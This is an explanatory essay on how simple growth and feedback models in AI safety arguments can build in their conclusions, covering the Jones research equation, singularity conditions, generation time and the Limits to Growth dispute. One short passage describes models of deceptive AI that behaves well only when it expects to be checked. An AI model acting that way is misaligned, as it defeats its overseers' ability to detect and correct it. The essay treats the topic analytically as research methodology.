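# How toy dynamical models in AI safety arguments can build in their own conclusions

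## What toy dynamical models are and what AI safety arguments use them for

A toy dynamical model is a deliberately simple formal model of how something changes over time. It links a few quantities with an equation or a rule and leaves out nearly everything else, so that a single mechanism is easy to see. Ecologists use such models to study predators and prey, and economists use them to study growth. AI safety researchers use them mostly for questions with little historical evidence, such as how fast AI capability might rise once AI systems do the research that improves AI.

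Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, describe toy models as strongly idealised models that use very few causal factors and refer to a real phenomenon. One of their examples is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation. Two kinds of agents start at random positions on a grid, and an agent moves to a nearby empty spot if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds, the grid separates into blocks of one colour, although the agents would prefer a mixed city. The model leaves out income and education and assumes unrealistic starting positions, so it can't be used to map segregation in a real city such as Chicago. But it shows that mild preferences can be enough to produce segregation, which isn't obvious before running the model.

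### The vocabulary, on one equation

Most of the terms needed here fit on what Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, suggests may be the best-known differential equation of all:

dA/dt = kA

The quantity A is a *state variable*, which changes over time in the model. It might stand for a population of rabbits or the capability of an AI system. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A is changing, and k is a *parameter*, a number that stays fixed during one run of the model. A *differential equation* relates a quantity to its own rate of change, and solving it means finding how the quantity must change over time to satisfy the equation at every moment. The solution here is exponential growth, A(t) = A₀eᵏᵗ, where A₀ is the starting value. With k at 0.1 per year, A grows by about 10.5% a year and doubles roughly every seven years.

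The *functional form* is the type of equation itself. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the doubling time, but the curve remains an exponential, and no positive value of k will make it level off or shoot up to infinity. For that, the modeller has to choose a different equation. Economists often build some flexibility in by raising A to a power:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

The power p, which Ord writes as r, is the *growth exponent*. It sets how strongly the present level of A affects its further growth. At p = 0 the level has no effect and A grows linearly. Between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. At p = 1 the equation reduces to the exponential one. Above 1, A grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a *finite-time singularity*.

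The table below compares three cases, with A₀ and k both set to 1.

| Time t | Linear, p = 0 (1 + t) | Exponential, p = 1 (eᵗ) | Hyperbolic, p = 2 (1/(1 − t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

The three curves differ in how long A takes to double. On the straight line, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. On the exponential, every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69 units. On the hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. Yet at t = 0.25 the highest curve is less than 7% above the lowest, so someone who measured A then with an error of 10% could not tell which curve it was on.

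Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Modellers usually assume that the equation stops matching reality before then. One way to model this is to add a braking term. The equation dA/dt = kA − kA²/K gives a *logistic* curve, an S-shape that flattens out at the height K. The braking term is there from the start, but at first it is too small to notice. Suppose k is 1, A starts at 1 and K is 1,000. At t = 2, the logistic curve is at 7.34 and the pure exponential is at 7.39. At t = 10, they are at 957 and about 22,000.

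### Three terms from AI forecasting

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI capability rises rapidly because AI does much of the research on AI. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so doubling the chips and making the software five times as efficient gives ten times the effective compute. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and is commonly misread as the time the system works alone.

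Modellers often use effective compute or time horizon as A, and neither is as solid as a single number suggests. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, pointed out in August 2026 that effective compute can't be defined without a separate measure of capability, because "more efficient" means reaching an equal capability with less computing power. Time horizons depend on the tasks in the test. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still rising exponentially,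 but models remain weaker on work that calls for judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A "capability" curve may therefore show progress only on the kinds of work that are easy to score.

### Four families of models

The largest family of models is about how fast AI could improve itself. The state variable is usually capability or software efficiency, and much depends on a parameter like the exponent p. The question became pressing in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most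 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate in detail. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Judging whether it compounds requires a model, because the answer depends on functional form, which one measured speed-up does not determine.

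Researchers use models of *AI races* to study whether competition erodes safety. Firms or countries choose how much care to take, and the state variable may be the share of developers who cut corners. Typical parameters are the value of finishing first and the probability that rushing causes a disaster. The list of available actions matters as much as the parameter values. For example, a firm that can only "rush" or "be careful" cannot inspect a rival or sign an agreement with it.

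A third group addresses the worry that training might favour *deceptive AI*, which behaves well only when it expects someone to check. In a simple model, training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and the modeller tracks the share of deceptive behaviour from round to round. Obvious parameters include the probability of detection and the penalty that follows.

Researchers use models of *AI feedback* to study whether a loop between AI outputs and inputs runs away or settles, for instance when developers train a system on text that earlier systems wrote. Many of these models use difference equations, which advance in discrete steps. Suppose each round multiplies the previous effect by g and adds one unit, so that xₙ₊₁ = gxₙ + 1. Starting from zero with g = 0.5, the sequence is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With g = 1.5 it is 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and so on, growing without limit.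 The threshold is g = 1, so a modeller who allows only values on one side of it has decided in advance whether the loop settles.

### Possibility, mechanism and forecast

Readers can fairly demand more of a model for some uses than for others. The least demanding use is to show that something is *possible*. Ord retells an example that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI supplies the labour that keeps computer speeds doubling. Each doubling then also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next one takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. To make this point, Solomonoff needed consistent assumptions and correct arithmetic, but no measurements.

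The result is weak because it refutes little more than the claim that accelerating progress is incoherent. Ord notes that faster chips have in fact required ever more labour and capital, and that there are practical limits on how quickly a new generation can be produced. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, a philosophical paper on toy models, makes the general point that models of markets or populations exclude factors known to influence the real ones. Something possible in the model may be impossible once those factors are included.

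A model can also help *explain a mechanism*. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the loop of AI improving AI into stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson uses these stages to sort the evidence. The METR findings made the first link look much stronger than Davidson had thought. They gave less evidence about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit research effort later. This is a sensible use of a simple model, and it doesn't require predicting any dates.

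It does need the links to correspond to real causes, which is harder to establish than it may seem, since different causes can produce the same curve. AI progress could speed up because AI adds labour, because firms buy more chips, or because researchers have reached an easier part of the problem. Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier. Reutlinger and colleagues distinguish models that are based on a well-confirmed theory from those that are not, which they call autonomous. A model of one planet circling the Sun is based on Newtonian mechanics, so a physicist can work out how much error comes from ignoring the other planets. Schelling's model has no such theory behind it. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that some autonomous models are best read as showing how something could happen, not how it did. The AI models are mostly autonomous too. Several models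 of takeoff borrow from the economics of research and growth, which gives them some support, but economists developed that theory for human researchers.

*Forecasting* is the most demanding use. The modeller needs parameter values, a reason to think the functional form will hold over the whole forecast range, and a fair account of the uncertainty in both. Ideally, the modeller also runs a *backtest*, which checks whether the model reproduces past data that was not used to set it. Reutlinger and colleagues observe that most toy models are not suited to precise quantitative prediction. Models of AI research are also difficult to backtest. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa writes that a backtest is probably not feasible, because automation is the main effect in the model and AI automated very little research before 2025.

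Later evidence can still show that a forecast was wrong. Lifland and colleagues, who work on the AI Futures Project's model, used METR's estimate to infer that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. Either the model was badly off or METR's estimate is too high, and they concluded that the model was wrong.

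In practice these uses overlap. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* has a modest aim for its model, which it presents in a chapter headed "A toy model to demonstrate the dynamics". Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. A LessWrong commenter objected that the paper doesn't stress enough how crude its estimates are, and pointed to its 40 pages and its simulation with randomly drawn parameters. The objection seems fair as a criticism of the presentation, since few readers remember a caveat along with the number it qualifies. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were listing a toy model of Davidson's among their forecasting methods. That model yields superintelligence in about a year if software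 improvements alone are enough to keep progress accelerating, which is the point in dispute.

### Why people build them anyway

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues for modelling mainly because it lets other people see the assumptions that forecasters make with or without a model. The project's forecasters weigh many arguments and trends, and a model lets them do so "transparently and explicitly, as opposed to implicitly and all in our head". They acknowledge that only some of the parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They put the model on a website where readers can replace guesses they disagree with.

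When an argument is written as an explicit model, critics can change specific assumptions and see whether the result changes, which is seldom possible when people disagree about an intuition. Kwa found the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, hard to understand and too sensitive to one of its inputs. He wrote a version with eight parameters, listed every assumption he had changed, and still got nearly complete automation of AI research in the early 2030s.

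Such criticism has to cover the equations as well as the numbers put into them. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median date for the full automation of coding moved by roughly three to five years. The project said that changes to the modelling had shifted its views more than all the new evidence it had seen. Readers who try different values on the website will not find errors in the equations. They also will not find a built-in conclusion, which is a result that holds for every value the model allows but that plausible alternatives left out of the model would reverse.

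## How to tell a built-in conclusion from an ordinary deduction

The phrase "built-in conclusion" could describe any valid deduction, because the premises already contain the conclusion. If every firm in a race cuts corners, and Acme is in the race, then Acme cuts corners, and no new fact is needed to show it. By that standard the results of good models are built in too, and a critic who complains that a result follows from its assumptions has shown only that the derivation is valid.

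The charge needs to be about something else, namely the alternatives that the modeller left out.

### A test

To test for a built-in conclusion, a reader can first write the conclusion as a statement that could turn out false. The next step is to list the parameter values and functional forms that informed people find plausible, preferably before running the model. The reader can then check whether the conclusion fails under any of them that the model allows.

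One test is to list the plausible cases and check whether the model allows any that would overturn its conclusion. If it does, the conclusion is an ordinary deduction that depends on a *deciding parameter*, whose value settles whether the conclusion holds and still has to be measured. If the list contains such cases but the model excludes them all, the conclusion is built in. If nobody can find a plausible case that would overturn the conclusion, it is robust, at least as far as the list is complete.

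The basic epidemic model is a good example of an ordinary deduction. It divides a population of N people into those who can still catch a disease (S), those who are infectious (I) and those who have recovered. The number of infectious people changes according to

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the daily recovery rate. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow if β is larger than γ. Epidemiologists call the ratio β/γ the basic reproduction number, R₀. If people stay infectious for five days on average, γ is 0.2. The disease then spreads if β is 0.3, which makes R₀ 1.5, and dies out if β is 0.15, which makes R₀ 0.75. The same equation gives both outcomes, and epidemiologists can estimate R₀ from case records.

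The growth equation dA/dt = kA, with k required to be positive, implies that A will eventually exceed any given level. A reaches 1,000 times its starting value in 69 years if k is 0.1 per year, and in 14 years if k is 0.5. Better data on k would improve the estimated date but could not overturn the conclusion. The model excludes the possibility that k shrinks as the easy problems run out, or that growth levels off at 500 times the starting value, though someone who knows the subject might well expect either.

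The test still requires judgement, because people can disagree about who is informed and what is plausible. A reasonable rule is to list an alternative if someone who knows the subject can give a reason for it, and to remove it only on the basis of a measurement or a counterargument. A model can restrict a range for good reason, as the epidemic model does when it rules out negative recovery rates.

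### Five routes to a built-in conclusion

A modeller could spoil the epidemic model in five different ways, all of which are worth looking for in models of AI.

The crudest way to build in a conclusion is to restrict the parameter range. In a simple epidemic model, an epidemic occurs whenever R₀ is above 1, so if the modeller considers only values between 1.2 and 3, every run produces one. Running the model a thousand times with values drawn at random from that range adds no evidence about whether R₀ is above 1.

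The functional form can have the same effect. If the modeller drops the factor S/N because it is close to 1 at the start, the equation gives exponential growth. With β at 0.3 and γ at 0.2, ten cases in a city of a million people become more than a million cases after about 115 days. In the full equation, the disease runs short of people to infect, and the epidemic ends after reaching about 58% of the city.

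Even the full equation treats β as fixed, although people who hear of an outbreak often stay at home. If R₀ is 1.5, infections start to fall once people cut their contacts by more than a third, so a model in which nobody can react will overstate the epidemic. A model with several decision-makers has the same flaw if it leaves out an action they could take in reality.

A model's conclusion can also depend on the scale on which the modeller measures the outcome. The cumulative number of cases can never fall, so on that scale an epidemic never improves, whatever β and γ are. Measures of AI progress raise a similar problem. Suppose a system's success rate on a test rises from 50% to 90%, then to 99% and 99.9%, in successive years. The yearly gain shrinks from 40 percentage points to 9 and then to 0.9, but the failure rate falls fivefold in the first year and tenfold in each of the next two. Whether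 progress is slowing down therefore depends on which scale the modeller chooses.

Finally, a conclusion can be built into the threshold that defines the outcome. At an R₀ of 0.75, ten imported cases lead to an average of 40 cases in total before the disease dies out. A modeller who defines an epidemic as more than 20 cases will therefore tend to find one even though the disease cannot sustain itself. Scale and threshold are easy to overlook because the equations themselves may be sound.

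### The dispute over *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known argument about built-in conclusions concerns World3, a computer model of the world that Meadows, Meadows and colleagues presented in their 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. As Hecox (1976) recounts in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, the model linked population, food, industrial capital, non-renewable resources and pollution. In the standard run, growth continued until resources ran short, and then industry, food supply and population declined before 2100. More optimistic assumptions still led to growth followed by collapse, except in runs where society deliberately stabilised population and capital.

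World3 was too large to be called a toy model. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) describes it as having about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. But World3 grew out of a smaller model by Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had developed a method for simulating feedback in companies and cities, and Hecox judges that the two models have essentially the same structure and conclusions.

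William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, attacked Forrester's version in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He summarised his main objections in an interview that Oltmans (1974) published in *On Growth*. Forrester assumed that population grows faster as people become richer, whereas nearly every study had found the opposite. The model had no technological progress. It also had no prices, so firms kept using up scarce resources without recycling or looking for substitutes. Nordhaus had built a simplified version and found that changing only the population assumption gave entirely different results.

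The modellers had a good answer to Nordhaus's criticism on population. According to Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), an account by a defender of the Limits work, Nordhaus had taken one equation, held all but one of its variables constant, and compared the resulting curve with data from countries where those variables also differed. When Forrester ran the complete model, birth rates fell with income, roughly as in the data. Anyone auditing a model should therefore be aware that an assumption that looks absurd in isolation may produce reasonable results in the full model.

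Forrester's other answers are weaker. In his own interview with Oltmans, he argued that prices determine who gets a scarce resource but can't put more of it in the ground. That is true, but people may still be able to substitute other resources. On technology, Forrester said that the model counted scientific knowledge as part of capital because both accumulate through investment and decay. Knowledge in the model therefore wears out like machinery. Nordhaus wanted the model to include instead a steady rise in the output obtainable from the same inputs, which economists had measured for a century.

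The longest rebuttal was *Models of doom*, by Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex, published in 1973 with a reply from the Limits team. The Sussex group examined World3 sector by sector. Its pollution specialists objected that using a single variable for all pollutants distracted from local problems that governments could still solve. Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist in the group, argued that the model left out people's capacity to change social arrangements once conditions became intolerable. The Limits team argued that delay made it unsafe to rely on such adaptation, because a society that waits until the limits are unmistakable will have waited too long. Hecox points out that the critics never properly explained why people would notice in time, so although the model did leave out adaptation, the effect of including it was uncertain.

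The team's optimistic runs may not have revealed the problem, because even a large one-off improvement does little against compounding growth. By Nordhaus's account, Forrester's model started with enough resources for 400 years at the current rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, that stock lasts about 86 years, and doubling it adds only about 22 more.

Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, made this point with a much smaller model. Output depends on labour, capital, land and natural resources, and with Nordhaus's figures for their relative importance, output per head grows at the rate

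g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) / 0.8

where n is population growth, μ is the rate at which resource use declines as the stock runs down, and h is the rate of technological progress. The Limits models had no ongoing progress, which corresponds to h = 0. Then g is negative for every positive n and μ, and living standards can only fall. With n at 1% and μ at 0.5%, they fall by about 0.3% a year. But any h above 0.25% a year reverses the conclusion, and the historical rate in developed countries was 1 to 2%. At 1%, living standards rise by about 0.9% a year.

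By the test above, the collapse was largely built in. It occurred under every assumption the team tried, short of deliberately stopping growth, but the team didn't try a plausible alternative supported by a century of data. The weaker claim that the use of a finite stock can't grow exponentially for ever still holds, but as American Scientist observes, showing that doesn't require an elaborate computer model.

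Nordhaus's reversal also depends on a functional form. The equation for g assumes an *elasticity of substitution* (σ) of exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, production requires natural resources, and in the long run output grows only at the rate h − μ, so output per head rises only if h is greater than n + μ. With the same figures, the threshold for h rises from 0.25% to 1.5%, the middle of the historical range. Nordhaus accepts the general point, calling the dispute "ultimately an empirical matter" and adding that critics would have gone too far if they had declared decline impossible.

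Nordhaus, who later became known for models of the economics of climate change, faced a similar criticism himself. In Naked Capitalism's *The Cost of Climate Change* (2019), the economist Steve Keen complains that Nordhaus simply assumed that economic damage follows a quadratic curve. If three degrees of warming costs 2% of output, a quadratic puts the cost of six degrees at 8%, while a curve that rises with the fourth power of temperature puts it at 32%, so the reassuring figure needs as much support as the Limits team's alarming one.

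Agreement with past data may not settle such disputes. A comparison of World3 with data for 1970 to 2000, mentioned in American Scientist, reported a close match. But the steep declines in the standard run come later, so the match is weak evidence for a collapse.

### Chameleon models

Meadows and colleagues often defended the graphs in *Limits* as showing tendencies of the system rather than predictions. *American Scientist* finds this hard to reconcile with the book's blunt statements about the next hundred years, or with Forrester's testimony to a congressional committee in the 1970s, which recommended slowing population growth by reducing investment in industry and food production. Allen's 1975 RAND critique, *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, also concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated the case for their model as a policy tool.

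In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) calls a model a *chameleon* when its assumptions have doubtful connections to the real world, yet people apply its conclusions there without enough scrutiny. Pfleiderer's examples come from finance and economics. In a passage quoted in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss 2014), Pfleiderer describes how a chameleon begins as a "bookshelf" model, whose assumptions are realistic enough that readers don't immediately dismiss them. A bookshelf model is not a problem until someone restates "under these assumptions, X follows" as "this model shows X" and uses X to argue about what governments should do. If someone else then attacks the assumptions, a defender can reply that the model was only ever an illustration.

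Pfleiderer also rejects two principled defences. One is that all models deserve equal standing until decisive tests are available, which would give an arbitrary model the same authority as a well-supported one. The other comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we should judge a model by its predictions and not its assumptions. mathbabe's *Chameleon models* (2014), a blog post on Pfleiderer's paper, suggests that assumptions matter more when a model is used where the stakes are higher. Friedman's defence is also hard to apply to models of AI takeoff because they are difficult to backtest.

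A modeller can't prevent every misuse, and readers may be the ones who turn a model into a chameleon. Lifland and colleagues use Davidson's toy model of takeoff in forecasting. That alone doesn't make it a chameleon, but its assumptions now need as much scrutiny as those of any forecast.

### Models too simple to contain the danger

A simple model can exaggerate a danger, but it can also make one look unreal by leaving no way for it to happen. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, illustrate this with a rocket aimed at the Moon. A sceptic says that the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model used to check this argument can ignore air resistance and even treat the Earth as flat. It can't treat the Moon as stationary, because that would guarantee a hit, and the hit would be no evidence against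 the sceptic.

Many simple test environments for AI are built in a way that rules out some of the problems people worry about. One common worry is that people can't state exactly what they want from an AI system. In a gridworld, a small board on which a simulated agent moves from square to square, the designer can usually state the goal exactly in terms of the squares. Another worry is that an AI system might find a harmful strategy that its designers never considered. If a door in the simulation can only be open or closed, no agent can discover that it could break the door down. Good behaviour in such an environment is therefore not evidence against either worry, though it may be informative about other things.

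Meeting this requirement does not make a model useful. A model that contains the relevant mechanism can still be useless, for instance because it has the wrong speeds for the rocket and the Moon. The same researchers concede that the models they know of that are rich enough to contain an AI catastrophe are not seriously meant to be accurate. These models show that there would be a problem if the world worked that way, but not whether it does. Models that are both rich and accurate enough may be too complicated to analyse.

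Rejecting a reassuring model because it omits a mechanism can make a claim of danger impossible to refute, since every model omits something. This happens if people defending the claim can point to a different missing mechanism after each result. To avoid this, they should name in advance the mechanisms their argument relies on, and accept evidence about each one separately. The failure of a reassuring model is also not evidence that the danger is real.

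### An audit in seven steps

These points can form a procedure that works on any small model. Nordhaus's equation for living standards is a good example because it is short and both sides of the dispute can use it.

1. State the claim and its use. "Living standards could fall" and "living standards will fall this century" need different evidence, and a proposal to restrict investment needs the second. Write down the scale and the threshold as well: output per head is one possible measure of living standards, and "fall" might mean any decline or a decline by half.

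2. Write out the equations and mark each input as measured, estimated or guessed. Population growth is measured. The relative importance of labour and resources is estimated. The assumption that σ equals 1 is closer to a guess, and it is easy to miss because no symbol for it appears in the equation. List the actions open to any decision-makers too.

3. Find where the claim fails. Here that means setting g to zero, which gives h = 0.2n + 0.1μ. If no permitted value makes the claim fail, look for plausible values or mechanisms that the modeller has excluded.

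4. Try rival forms, including at least one that an opponent would choose, and fit each to the same past data. Setting σ below 1 raises the required rate of progress from 0.25% to 1.5%. If several forms agree, check that they don't all share the assumption in dispute.

5. Vary everything together. With σ back at 1, suppose population growth is 2% instead of 1%, or resource use declines by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, or labour's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while that of resources rises from 0.1 to 0.2. None of these changes alone lifts the threshold above 0.45%. All three together lift it to 1%, the bottom of the historical range. Someone who changed one number at a time would have thought the result much safer than it is.

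6. Anchor the deciding parameter, which means finding a measurement that fixes or bounds it. For h there is the historical rate of 1 to 2%, but that comes from developed countries and may not hold for the whole world or for the future. Nordhaus reports that growth in American labour productivity, a related measure, dropped from 2.9% a year in 1948–1973 to 0.9% in 1973–1989. For σ, the equation offers no anchor at all.

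7. Report the claim with its conditions. With population growing by 1% a year and resource use declining by 0.5%, living standards keep rising if technological progress exceeds about 0.25% a year and other inputs can readily replace natural resources. If they can't, progress has to exceed about 1.5%.

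## Checking the growth equation in models of self-improving AI

Several recent models of takeoff start from an equation that has nothing to do with AI. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster. The exponent β, which is above zero, represents ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers achieves half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

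### From research to takeoff

To apply this to AI, modellers let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work AI does per unit of computing power. In the simplest version, AI also does all the research. If C is the available computing power, the supply of labour is

L = CA

so software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

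dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, δC^λ is a fixed number, k. The result is the power law dA/dt = kAᵖ, with

p = 1 + λ − β

Doubling A now multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more AI researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the problems get harder. Growth accelerates if λ > β, which is equivalent to p > 1. Ord points out that the model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, and so an explosion of efficiency rather than intelligence.

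To solve the equation, divide both sides by Aᵖ and integrate. For any p other than 1, this gives

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) − (p − 1)kt

When p is above 1, the left-hand side is 1 divided by a positive power of A. It falls in a straight line over time, and A becomes infinite when it reaches zero, at

t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

The table gives this time for three values of p, with A₀ = k = 1, along with the times at which A passes some finite levels. It also includes the exponential for comparison.

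| p | A reaches 10 | A reaches 1,000 | A reaches 1 million | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 2.30 | 6.91 | 13.82 | never |
| 1.01 | 2.28 | 6.67 | 12.90 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 2.06 | 4.99 | 7.49 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the pattern in the last column in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He showed that if the exponent is (n + 1)/n, the singularity comes at t = n. The singularity comes later as the exponent falls toward 1, but it disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

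The other columns are more useful for judging the singularity as a prediction. With p at 1.01, A reaches a million only 7% sooner than it does on the exponential, which never becomes infinite. By t = 50, halfway to the singularity, A is already about 10³⁰. Whether p is slightly above 1 or exactly 1 determines whether A becomes infinite in finite time, but it has almost no effect on the part of the curve that anyone would live through.

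### What the power law settles in advance

Whether this equation builds in its conclusion depends on which conclusion someone draws. The claim that AI progress will accelerate is an ordinary deduction, because the model allows β to be larger than λ, and the claim fails if it is. Researchers can therefore try to measure which is larger.

People who make the first claim often add that growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. No value of p can make this second claim fail, because every p above 1 leads to a singularity. Faster-than-exponential growth and growth to a singularity also coincide in the more elaborate model in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which starts from the same research equation. Tadepalli defines an explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration and notes that defining it as a singularity would give the same results.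 This overlap is harmless if the question is whether progress accelerates, but it can't support any inference from acceleration to infinity.

To see what the power law leaves out, Ord replaces it with an unspecified function, dA/dt = f(A). When A is growing at the rate f(A), it takes a time of dA/f(A) to climb a small distance dA. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

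t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity in finite time, which is a singularity. The function must also stay positive, or growth stops before then. If the integral is infinite, A may grow without limit but stays finite at every point in time. Faster-than-exponential growth requires less, only that f(A)/A rise without limit.

The function f(A) = A log A meets the weaker requirement and fails the stronger one. Its integral is log(log A), which grows extremely slowly but has no upper bound. Provided A starts above 1, the solution is

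A(t) = A₀^(eᵗ)

which is an exponential inside an exponential. Starting from 2.72, A passes 1,600 at t = 2, 500 million at t = 3 and 5 × 10²³ at t = 4, and it is still finite at every later date.

One argument for this form assumes that each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the research community grows. If there are A researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to log A, total progress is proportional to A log A. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil making a similar argument about networks. The value of a network of size n to each user grows as log n, so its total value grows as n log n.

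Still, small changes to the equation can change the kind of growth it produces. If ideas get even slightly harder to find on balance, A log A becomes something like A^0.99 log A, and growth eventually falls below exponential. If they get easier to find on balance, the singularity returns. Moravec tried A(1 + log A), which gave a double exponential, and then A(1 + log A)^2, which gave a singularity at t = 1. Ord concedes that this possibility would be little more than a footnote if it were the only objection to the power law.

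The choice of growth equation matters when interpreting data. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) puts the singularity about 12 years away, and the date depends only on AI's initial growth rate and how human intelligence compares with AI. The paper also suggests that an upward bend on a logarithmic plot can be a sign of an approaching finite-time singularity. Ord gives a counterexample in which AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued for two years, capability would reach about 80 million times its starting level and the curve on that plot would bend upwards throughout, without approaching a singularity.

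The opposite confusion also occurs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sensibly calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, but it also treats hyperbolic growth as the only kind that reaches a true singularity. If A starts above 1 and grows at the rate A(log A)², it becomes infinite in finite time without following a hyperbola, so evidence against hyperbolic growth is not necessarily evidence against a singularity.

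### The time one trip around the loop takes

A differential equation feeds every improvement back into research immediately. In practice, someone first has to design the improvement, train a model with it, test the result and put it to use. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*, epidemiologists' term for the interval between one infection and the next.

The case p = 2 shows how much this can matter. With time in years, the curve for dA/dt = A² from A = 1 becomes infinite after one year. Now suppose that improvements take effect only once a year:

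Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

If A starts at 1, its yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1806, then about 3.3 million after five years and about 10¹³ after six. A grows extremely fast but is finite in every year, because only finitely many steps come before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Replacing A² with something larger, such as e^A, would not change that.

Shortening the steps brings the two versions closer, but they still disagree. With steps of a tenth of a year, A is only 6.1 after one year, when the continuous curve has reached infinity. A passes 16,000 after a year and a half and 26 million a tenth of a year later. The continuous equation is a good approximation while A takes many steps to double, but it becomes a poor one once A doubles within a step.

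Replacing yearly jumps with smooth progress isn't enough to restore the singularity. Companies run many AI projects at once, so progress does look smooth from outside. But suppose progress at each moment depends on the capability, A, that AI had T years earlier. Progress over the next T years then depends only on past values of A, which are all finite, so A is still finite at the end of that period. The same argument applies to every later period of T years, so A never becomes infinite in finite time.

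A singularity is possible only if the generation time itself shrinks towards zero. If Tₙ is the length of the nth trip around the loop and Aₙ is the capability after it, Ord proves that there is a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- Aₙ grows without limit as n increases.

If successive trips take ½ a year, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, so A becomes infinite within the year even if each trip adds just 1. If they take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each trip adds.

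A process without a singularity can be more dangerous to people alive at its start than a process with one, so the theorem does not rank processes by how alarming they are. Ord compares two extreme cases to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, and there is no singularity. In the second, the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A, but there is a singularity. If A starts at 1, the first process takes it past 10⁶⁰⁰ in little more than two years. The second has added only about 415 to A after 99 years, and A becomes infinite about a year and a half later.

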